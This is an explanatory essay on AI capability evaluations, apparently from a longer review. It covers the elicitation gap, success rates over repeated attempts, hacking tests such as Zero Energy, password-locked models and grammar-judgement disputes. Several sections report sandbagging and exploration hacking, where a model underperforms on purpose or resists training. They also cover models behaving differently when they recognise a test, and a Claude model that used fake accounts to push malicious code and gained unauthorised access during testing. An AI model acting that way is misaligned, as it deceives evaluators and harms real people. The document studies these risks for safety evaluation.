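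The models' individual decisions didn't follow the rule either. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50 percent should also decline it at 90 percent. Without the added line, one model was inconsistent in this way on 40 percent of the questions. Poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the only cause, because the threshold barely affected the models' decisions even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right.

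The four larger models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the penalty rose, so this failure may mostly affect small models. But wording matters for some larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer only above a certain level of confidence. A prompt they used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5 percent of the time until the threshold reached 80 percent. When they tried 20 paraphrases, 13 led Gemma to abstain more than 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 100 percent. A tester who had tried only the original prompt could easily have concluded that Gemma was unable to abstain.

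A tester can also decide when the model abstains by collecting an answer to every question, estimating the model's confidence in each, and discarding the answers below a threshold. In Moon's experiment this clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50 percent. But it requires a good estimate of confidence. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method did worse than the prompt at a threshold of 75 percent.

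No single penalty suits every wrong answer, because an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues argue that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the prompt states it, because the test-taker can adjust. The *Nature* article concedes that users rarely mention a confidence threshold. A model that follows a stated penalty perfectly may still misjudge how careful to be when nobody states one.

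Any rule that gives zero for an unanswered question also gives a respectable score to a model that answers none. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. The tested model that answered least often still attempted 42 percent of the questions. Still, a score near zero can come from a model that is right as often as it is wrong or from one that rarely answers, so a benchmark should report the share of questions attempted alongside the net score.

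Finally, sorting every response into right, wrong or "don't know" leaves no room for an answer such as "probably 1912, but I'd check". At present, such hedges are only a weak warning of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers with a hedge were wrong 64 percent of the time and answers without one 40 percent, and 75 percent of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Some of the questions left out what they were referring to, so models that answered them had to guess what was meant. The models stated their assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 such answers. A three-way scoring rule would give those 27 the same marks as the other 444 if their guesses were equally accurate, even though the 27 give the reader a chance to spot a mistake.

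## Effort, tools and training in evaluations of AI capabilities

A company deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know what the system could do for someone determined to misuse it. A system might fail when a tester asks it once, in a short prompt and without tools, to help break into a hospital's network, yet still be able to help an attacker do so. The attacker could reword the prompt, leave the system running overnight, connect it to hacking software or train it further. Evaluators whose results inform safety decisions therefore try to get the best performance they can from the system.

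The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation obtained from a system and the performance better elicitation would have obtained. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, credits the idea to Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which all test models. In 2024, Apollo Research observed that models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with them. *Frontier Lag* argues that a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

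### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if at least one reasonable prompt would get it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not.

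On this definition, one reasonable prompt that works shows that a model has an ability. To show that a model lacks it, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. The best result testers obtain is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that reliably gave instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. The document concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

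A failure can still be good evidence. If skilled testers spend months on a model and fail, most attackers will probably fail too. But the strength of this evidence depends on the testers' effort, so a report of a failure is of little use unless it also describes what they tried.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition leaves out abilities that appear only after a little extra training. Someone who can download a model's weights can do that training, so the definition is too narrow for open-weight models.

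### Prompts

Changing the prompt is the easiest form of elicitation and can make a large difference, as Jo's car-wash experiment showed. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could evidently give the better answers, but a tester who happened to write like an uneducated user wouldn't have seen them.

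More elaborate prompts don't always help, though. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in two styles. One resembled an exam, with marking criteria and requests to show the working, and the other resembled everyday use and asked only for the answer. The exam style lengthened the model's reasoning by a few hundred to more than a thousand characters, but the gains in accuracy were small or inconsistent. When the task was to repair code, the exam style led the model to put its answer in the required wrapper more often, but the repairs were no better.

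The wording also changed which mistakes the model made. Praising caution in the prompt led the model to hedge more and make fewer confident errors, while praising competence led to shorter, riskier answers. A tester who cares about dangerous mistakes could therefore disagree with one who cares about total accuracy about which prompt elicits more capability.

### Reasoning and running time

A model that reasons before it answers needs enough tokens to finish. In Fan's JSON experiment, a tight token limit hid much of what Claude Haiku 4.5 could do. But extra reasoning doesn't always help. Urdu versions of Ahmed and colleagues' exam-style headings could lower the model's accuracy at the higher of two reasoning settings.

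For agents, the budget can run to hours or days. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
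|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, all three models would have scored zero. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half, and the two would have looked further apart than they do in the table. These are rough estimates, because a model that knows about a deadline might work faster. The runs were also inexpensive, and a test capped at $50 per run could easily have missed an ability that any company or criminal group could afford to use.

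### The number of attempts

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*P*(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If *p* is 5 percent, the chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one success is 64 percent. The table gives the result for other values, in percent.

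| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 18 | 63 |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 64 | 99 |
| 30 | 30 | 83 | over 99 | over 99 |

Real success rates often fall in this range. Before Zero Energy, AISI used a 32-step attack on a simulated network called The Last Ones. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, a later version in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If a model's true success rate is 30 percent, a tester who allows only three attempts has about a one in three chance of seeing no successes.

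Ten attempts are also too few to detect small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the later version completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that no earlier model had passed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

Ruling out a low success rate takes many failed attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt will fail 59 times in a row about one time in 20. So a tester who wants to exclude that rate with the usual 95 percent confidence needs 59 failures and no successes, and the result applies only to the prompt and tools tested.

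The formula can also mislead in the other direction, because average success rates hide differences between tasks. Imagine two models that each average 5 percent on 20 tasks. One has a 5 percent chance on every task, and with 20 attempts at each it will probably solve about 13. The other always solves one task and never solves the rest, so extra attempts don't help. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on what repeated attempts could achieve, and the true figure is lower if some tasks are harder than others. Attempts also stop being independent if the model gets feedback on its earlier failures.

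The number of challenges a model "solved at least once" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once. A model with only a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would be expected to do as well given 47 attempts at each challenge. Irregular's average success rates are more informative. On a set of longer attack scenarios, the average rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On challenges to find unknown flaws in real products, it rose from 17 to 39 percent at the "hard" level, and neither model solved any at the "elite" level above it.

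One success in many attempts is enough for some tasks but not for others. A thief who can try a thousand passwords needs only one to work. But someone who asks for medical advice 20 times and gets one correct answer benefits only if they can tell which one it is.

### Tools and scaffolds

Tools can remove an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested. Access to Python probably did this in the study by Beger and colleagues, where it raised o3's score on puzzles shown as pictures but not on the same puzzles in text.

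Such a score reflects the model and its tools together, which matters to a researcher who wants to know how well a model sees. It matters less in a safety evaluation, because an attacker would have the tools too. Capable models may not depend on the tools that testers supply. Constantin reports that in Zero Energy, the models built some tools of their own and repaired others.

A scaffold can also have several copies of a model work together or check each other. This sometimes lowers performance, as it did when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at the Tower of Hanoi. Gringras found that scaffolds can also change a model's scores on safety tests.

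A simple calculation shows how a sensible procedure can backfire. Suppose three copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question independently and the majority wins. If each copy is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>

Voting raises accuracy to about 65 percent when *p* is 60 percent, but lowers it to about 35 percent when *p* is 40 percent. The same scaffold therefore makes a model look better on questions it usually answers correctly and worse on those it usually gets wrong.

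Voting among three copies also uses three times as many tokens as running one. If a tester gives the single copy only its normal token budget, the comparison mixes the effect of voting with that of the extra computation. A fair comparison would give the single copy three times that budget, or report how many tokens each method used.

### Refusals

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often run separate software that blocks such requests, so a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. When Claude Opus 4.6 refused the scrambled problems of Golikov and colleagues, it had not lost its ability to do mathematics. People more easily mistake a refusal for inability when the task is dangerous, because they hope to see a refusal.

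Evaluators of hacking ability therefore usually test a version of the model without these protections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Testers who only have the public version must look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so testing with known ones again gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

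Measuring how much the protections reduce the danger is a separate task. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new jailbreak independently had the remaining 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk and makes the model refuse more of their requests. It could also be higher, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

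### Training a model to hide what it can do

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task, can draw out abilities that no prompt reveals. To find out how well this works, testers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training each one to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

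Because the score with the password is known, this is one of the few settings in which a tester can measure the elicitation gap directly. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the score without the password, *s*<sub>P</sub> the score with it, and *s*<sub>E</sub> the score after an attempt at elicitation, the share of the hidden ability that the attempt recovered is

(*s*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>)/(*s*<sub>P</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>)

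If a model scores 10 percent when locked and 60 percent with the password, fine-tuning that raises the locked score to 50 percent recovers 80 percent of the difference.

The researchers used models with about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. They first fine-tuned the locked models on examples of good answers. The table summarises the results on four tasks.

| Task | Source of the examples | Result |
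|---|---|---|
| Writing code | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password, after very few examples |
| Mathematics problems | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password, after very few examples |
| MMLU exam questions | The answer key | Close to the score with the password, but only after a few hundred examples |
| Explaining errors in code | Reference explanations | Well below the score with the password |

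On the tasks that required long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. A model can hardly learn to program from one worked solution, so it must already have had the ability. The exam questions probably required more examples because a model can learn so little about how to behave from a one-letter answer.

Fine-tuning on one recognisable group of problems also unlocked other groups, even those the researchers had locked with a different password. This is encouraging for testers, who can't expect to have examples of every dangerous task.

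The quality of the examples mattered much more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but never reached the level they had with the password, however many examples they were given. The examples for explaining errors in code were good, and the shortfall there was probably because the locked models couldn't imitate them closely. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples written by the unlocked version of the same model, the scores came very close to the target on every task.

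Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This also often recovered most of the hidden ability, as long as the model had reasonably good examples to start from.

These results support fine-tuning as a check on whether a model is holding back. They don't show that it would work on a model that has more knowledge than its testers, since nobody could write the good examples needed for fine-tuning. The locked models had also learned to imitate a weaker model, rather than chosen to hide anything, and had no reason to resist being trained to stop.

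*Exploration Hacking* (2026) considers a model that resists training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. If a model succeeds on 5 percent of its attempts, a batch of 20 has a 64 percent chance of containing a success to reward. If the model recognises that it is being trained and holds its success rate to one in 10,000, the chance falls to 0.2 percent. *Exploration Hacking* also points out that the hidden ability need not be dangerous. A model could deliberately do poor work when researching safety or monitoring other models, because good work might get it restricted.

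Enough fine-tuning may also teach a model something it couldn't do before, as children in the balance-scale experiments learned from watching the beam tip. For an ordinary model, without a password, the final score doesn't show whether training taught the ability or brought out one the model already had. A safety evaluator may not mind, because an attacker who could do the same training would end up with the same ability. But the score then measures what someone could train the model to do with a certain amount of effort.

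### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators worry about sandbagging, a sports term for playing below one's ability to gain an advantage later. Greenblatt and colleagues compare it to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from inspectors. A model that could tell an evaluation from ordinary use might do badly on dangerous tasks, or behave unusually well, during the evaluation.

It is hard to show that a model has behaved differently because it recognised a test. Ahmed and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "evaluation awareness", but the exam-style prompts asked for visible working and the everyday prompts asked for just the answer, so the model may only have been following instructions. A stronger experiment would keep the instructions the same and vary only the signs that the model is being tested.

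In an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October 2026 about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising that they were being evaluated.

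Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so repeating the test can't show which is correct. Their predictions differ when nothing looks like a test.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic examined four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. A model that attacks a real network it has reason to think is simulated has shown that it can fail to notice the difference. That is worrying, but it isn't evidence that the model would knowingly attack a real network.

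### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

The models' break-ins at Zero Energy are among the strongest results in any public evaluation of hacking ability, but several conditions affect how to interpret them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the network had no deliberately planted way in, and that its security controls were stronger. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

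AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which suits a test of what the models can do. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as they are in public use. Switching them off can't fully explain the success, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards and failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network. The speed of an attack made no difference to the success rate in this test, but it could matter a lot on a real network, where defenders would have more time to notice a slower attack. If a security team had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in each hour, a run of 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would go unnoticed about 45 percent of the time, and a run of 42.6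 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, about 11 percent of the time. The 5 percent figure is invented, and a model that knew about the defenders might take more care to hide.

Unlike the other two conditions, the extra access the models had at the start came from a setup error. It made the task easier than AISI had intended. Running the same models on a corrected network would show how much the extra access helped.

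The number of runs matters less. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about once in every 20 sets of 12, so the true rate could be well below 100 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI counts only the runs that finished. That is harmless if the other runs stopped for technical reasons, but it would overstate the model's success rate if they stopped because the model was stuck.

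None of this changes the main conclusion much. A model that can take over a hardened network without human help, at a median cost of $168, has a serious ability even if it needed a head start. AISI considers the results consistent with the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both models for cyber capability. The test doesn't measure how likely someone using the public version is to take over a company's network while people are monitoring it.

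### Safety arguments that rest on inability

Success in a test like Zero Energy is fairly easy to interpret, but interpretation is harder when a company argues that its model is safe because it can't do something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this kind of argument when it claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without anyone noticing. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes and that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

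The report put the risk of serious harm from misalignment, which is when a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, at "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the estimate because of recent security incidents involving its models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods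 would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked for no redactions.

If a model can't do much damage, its aims matter less, so when the evidence about its aims is weak, it makes sense to argue that the model is safe because its capabilities are limited. But this argument depends on how well testers elicited those capabilities. If they underestimated the model, little else in the assessment makes up for the mistake. The argument also stops applying as models improve.

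It is becoming harder to establish what the best models can't do. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks in the hope of quickly finding an upper limit, but didn't find one. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and, in an open-ended research task, concentrated on the wrong measures of success. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on judgement and past trends because the tasks weren't hard enough to show the model's limit.

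Anthropic had the same problem earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In February, the company had to decide whether the model could replace entry-level researchers, but it had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who work with a model every day use their own tools and prompts on real problems, and may draw out more of its abilities than a benchmark does. But 16 people from one company are a small and hardly independent sample.

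METR had much better access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Whose effort an evaluation should match

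Some developers' own rules now require a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities during testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks in which companies set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to what they find. In one framework, the company commits to fine-tuning the model on the ability being tested, or to giving the model whatever prompts, tools and scaffold improve its performance most, for example by having several copies work together. Under the same framework, the effort should reflect the resources of the people who might misuse the model.

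The assessment gave this framework 75 percent for elicitation. It called for the company to specify the resources it assumes an attacker has and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning. The rule depends on these details. Matching a teenager with a laptop may take a good prompt and an evening, while matching a government may take months of training.

Official documents are less specific. The Singapore Consensus says that assessing hazards requires eliciting dangerous capabilities, but calls the science of doing so "nascent". It also mentions that if evaluators publish a good method for drawing out a dangerous ability, the method would be useful to attackers too. Some details may have to go to regulators or outside reviewers instead of the public.

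A common objection to maximal elicitation is that it exaggerates what a system does in ordinary use. Most people ask once, in a few words, with every safeguard on. If a model has a 5 percent chance of success per attempt, these users will see it fail about 19 times out of 20, while an evaluator who allows 20 attempts will probably report that it can do the task. A business that bought the model because of that report could reasonably complain that it usually fails.

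The objection is right about ordinary use, but a safety evaluation is usually about the rare user who tries hardest. Tools and scaffolds that only specialists use today may also be part of an ordinary product next year, even if the underlying model stays the same. It is sensible to report both how the model does with a plain prompt, one attempt and its safeguards on, and how it does with as much help as a determined attacker could give it, stating the conditions for each figure. For hacking, OpenAI's refusal rates and AISI's break-ins each supply part of this, but they come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much protection the safeguards provide. Measuring that protection would take runs on the same network with the safeguards switched on.

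## Deciding whether a difference is one of competence or performance

A safety evaluator often needs only the best result that anyone has obtained from a system. A researcher who finds that a model fails where people succeed has the harder task of deciding whether the model lacks the ability or the test prevented the model from showing it. Researchers disagree about how to decide this, and some doubt that the question has an answer.

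### Fair tests for people and machines

Firestone thinks fair comparisons can often distinguish a system that lacks a competence from one that has it but is prevented from showing it, and offers three guidelines. The examples come from image classifiers that are now old, but the reasoning applies to any test.

One guideline is to give machines the same limits that humans have. Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a program that had recognised the cat now calls it a dog. The program reads every pixel, while the human eye blurs the picture before the brain gets it, so this difference doesn't necessarily show that programs see nothing like people do. When researchers designed alterations to fool programs fitted with a model of the retina, the altered cat also looked doglike to people, who tended to call it a dog if they saw it only briefly.

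Another way to tell is to give humans the same constraints as machines. Some programs label an apparently meaningless pattern of stripes a "crossword puzzle". They have to pick from a fixed list, so they can't answer "grey and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone asked people to pick from a similar list, people chose the program's label more often than chance would predict.

The last method is to fit the task separately to people and to programs. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the piece gets slightly smaller. Programs showed the same sudden collapse when researchers looked for the pieces that were critical for programs. Earlier tests by other researchers had suggested that programs don't rely on distinct features as people do, because their accuracy fell only gradually, but those tests used pieces from experiments on people.

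A fair test can also confirm a difference in competence. Nine image programs performed at or near chance when tested on whether two simple shapes were the same. People learned one of these problems from six examples, while the best program hadn't reliably beaten chance after a million. Limited visual acuity or a restrictive list of answers couldn't explain this, so Firestone concludes that programs of this design probably lacked the competence for the task.

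The guideline of fitting the task to the machine leaves the researcher the most freedom, so it is the easiest to misuse. A researcher could keep changing the task until the machine succeeds, and end up measuring a different ability.

### The human standard

A fair comparison also needs a realistic picture of people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". One example is the common criticism that neural networks need millions of examples while a child learns from one. Buckner replies that a child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and that the brain replays the experience during sleep. At ten images a second, ten minutes gives 6,000 views before any replay, and Buckner's own estimate is tens of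 thousands. The correction is fair, though a learner probably gains less from 6,000 nearly identical views than from 6,000 photographs of different toys.

People also make mistakes on tasks that seem trivial. *Language models and psychological sciences* cites a finding that about 20 percent of people believe 400 is more even than 798. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a double standard in grammar tests, where researchers dismiss people's errors as slips but expect a network to be almost perfect.

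Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of judging models unfairly. "Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that every failure shows a missing competence. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a success because the model's method differs from ours. They think competence depends on how general the method is, and that seems right. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people don't use that procedure, but one that looks up memorised sums can't, because it will fail on new ones.

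They also point out that obstacles can lie inside the model as well as in the task. A network that has learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic may still give wrong answers because memorised answers interfere with that method. Too little computation can have a similar effect. One experimental model had to fill in what was too big in a passage about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then had to buy larger jars. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

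Unequal preparation can reverse a comparison. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Both the models and the people may have learned something from their preparation.

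### Is there a competence to find?

Kloos and colleagues reject the search for a competence separate from performance. After finding that children judged the same cubes differently depending on how the cubes were presented, they concluded that "neither knowledge nor the lack of it can be isolated empirically." On their view, a performance comes from the relation between a task and a person with a particular history. They hold that a score can't overestimate or underestimate a child's "real" competence, because there is no separate quantity to estimate.

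Still, a person's history must have some lasting effect that they carry from one task to the next. If a child succeeds on many tasks that have little in common except density, "she knows about density" is a useful summary and predicts how she will do on another such task. The argument is a stronger objection to inferring knowledge from one task than to the idea of knowledge itself.

A different approach defines capability by what a system would do if it tried. Someone sitting on a beach can swim, for example, if an attempt would succeed. Millière and Rathkopf similarly define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. The approach explains why refusing a task is different from being unable to do it, and why a model can have an ability that stays hidden.

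It is hard to say what trying means for a machine. A model that only continues text may give a wrong answer because a wrong answer is a likely continuation. Testers can create "ideal conditions" by giving it clear instructions or fine-tuning it, but they must not teach it the ability they are testing.

### Two ways to test grammar

A dispute over whether language models know English grammar shows how much depends on these choices. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early ChatGPT directly: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked this ten times about each of 80 sentences, half of them grammatical.

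The models were right 57.2 percent of the time and answered "yes" 74.7 percent of the time, which works out to accepting about 82 percent of the grammatical sentences and 67 percent of the ungrammatical ones. They also often changed their answer when asked the same question again. Eighty native speakers did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and gave more stable answers. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

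Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means, as well as whether it knows grammar. They paired each sentence with a near-copy that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. It was the grammatical sentence nearly every time, except for sentences with one clause embedded in the middle of another, on which people had scored only 47 percent.

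They also repeated the direct question with the exact instructions the human participants had seen, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it wasn't. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, but davinci2 and davinci3 stayed close to chance.

In *Reply to Hu et al.*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that comparing two sentences is a different task from judging one. They argued that if probability reflects grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 60 percent of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58 percent for davinci3, about the same accuracy as with the direct questions. They also found that Hu's team had counted the answer "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct C. Their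 paper gives only that example, so it's hard to tell how much the coding affected the results.

### Why a single cut-off fails

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why a probability cut-off for grammaticality should work badly even for a model that has learned the grammar. The probability of a sentence depends both on whether it follows the rules and on how likely anyone is to express its message. For example, "He went to the store herself" breaks a rule but can be more probable than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because few sentences are about someone called Cordelia.

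Their argument can be put in a simplified form. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability of a message *m*, ε the small chance of making a grammatical mistake when expressing it, and *K* the number of different mistakes that are possible. The correct sentence *s* and a version *s*′ with one mistake then have roughly these probabilities:

*P*(*s*) ≈ *P*(*m*) × (1 − ε)

*P*(*s*′) ≈ *P*(*m*) × (1 − ε) × ε/*K*

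Dividing one by the other cancels the message and leaves

*P*(*s*)/*P*(*s*′) ≈ *K*/ε

If one message in 100 contains a mistake and there are 100 possible mistakes, a correct sentence is 10,000 times as probable as any one incorrect version of it. But if an incorrect sentence expresses a different message that is a million times as common, it is 100 times as probable as the correct one. Comparing matched pairs removes this problem, which remains with a single cut-off for all sentences. Results from 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences agreed with the researchers' predictions.

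This answers the objection about the cut-off, but it doesn't show that the models can judge a sentence on its own. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for that ability in the models' internal states. They took 50,000 sentences from ordinary text and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the originals from the copies using only the model's internal state at the end of each sentence.

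The probe also worked on unpaired test sentences written by people. The measure was how often a random acceptable sentence scored higher than a random unacceptable one, where guessing gives 50 percent. With the model Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only on English reached 83 percent on Swedish sentences and 70 percent on Japanese ones, compared with 66 and 59 percent for probability.

The probe might have been detecting plausibility rather than grammar, so the researchers also tested it on sentence pairs that differed only in plausibility. It did worse on these pairs than probability did, which suggests that the models represent grammar partly separately from how likely a sentence is. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes read out information that a network hardly uses.

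### What the grammar results support

Firestone's guidelines support using the version in which people and models got the same instructions and the same two answers. With these instructions, davinci3 lost its bias towards "yes" but still showed no ability to judge single sentences, so the bias was not the only reason for its failure. GPT-4 passed the same test, but it was not among the three original models, so its success is little evidence about them.

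The warning about human standards applies to both sides. Dentella and colleagues marked one type of sentence, such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", as ungrammatical, but 43 percent of people accepted it. If such answers count as variation or slips in people, they shouldn't automatically count as ignorance in a model. But the people judged single sentences, so their answers aren't directly comparable to a model's choice between two sentences either.

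Kloos and colleagues would expect the result to change with the task, as it did. Their approach is less able to explain why the tasks agree where they do. The larger the difference in probability between the two sentences of a pair, the more likely people were to accept the better one, with a correlation of about 0.7. This is easier to understand if the models had learned something about grammar that showed up across many sentences.

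A language model assigns probabilities to words whatever the prompt, so the paired test doesn't depend on whether the model is trying to judge grammar. The direct question does depend on this, and nobody in this exchange trained davinci3 on examples of good judgements, so it remains unclear whether davinci3 could have done better on that question.

The most reasonable conclusion is that the older models were sensitive to grammatical contrasts but bad at reporting whether a sentence was grammatical. It would be an overstatement to say either that they had learned no rules or that their grammar was fully human-like.

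Direct questions can still be hard for newer models. *M-GATE* (2026) uses direct questions about deliberately difficult sentences in many languages, and most models score at or near chance. A model's best and worst scores across three runs in the same language typically differ by 22 percentage points, about twice the difference that random variation would produce on a set of 100 items. A tester who ran such a test only once could easily mistake an unlucky run for a lack of competence.

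### Why smaller models lose more

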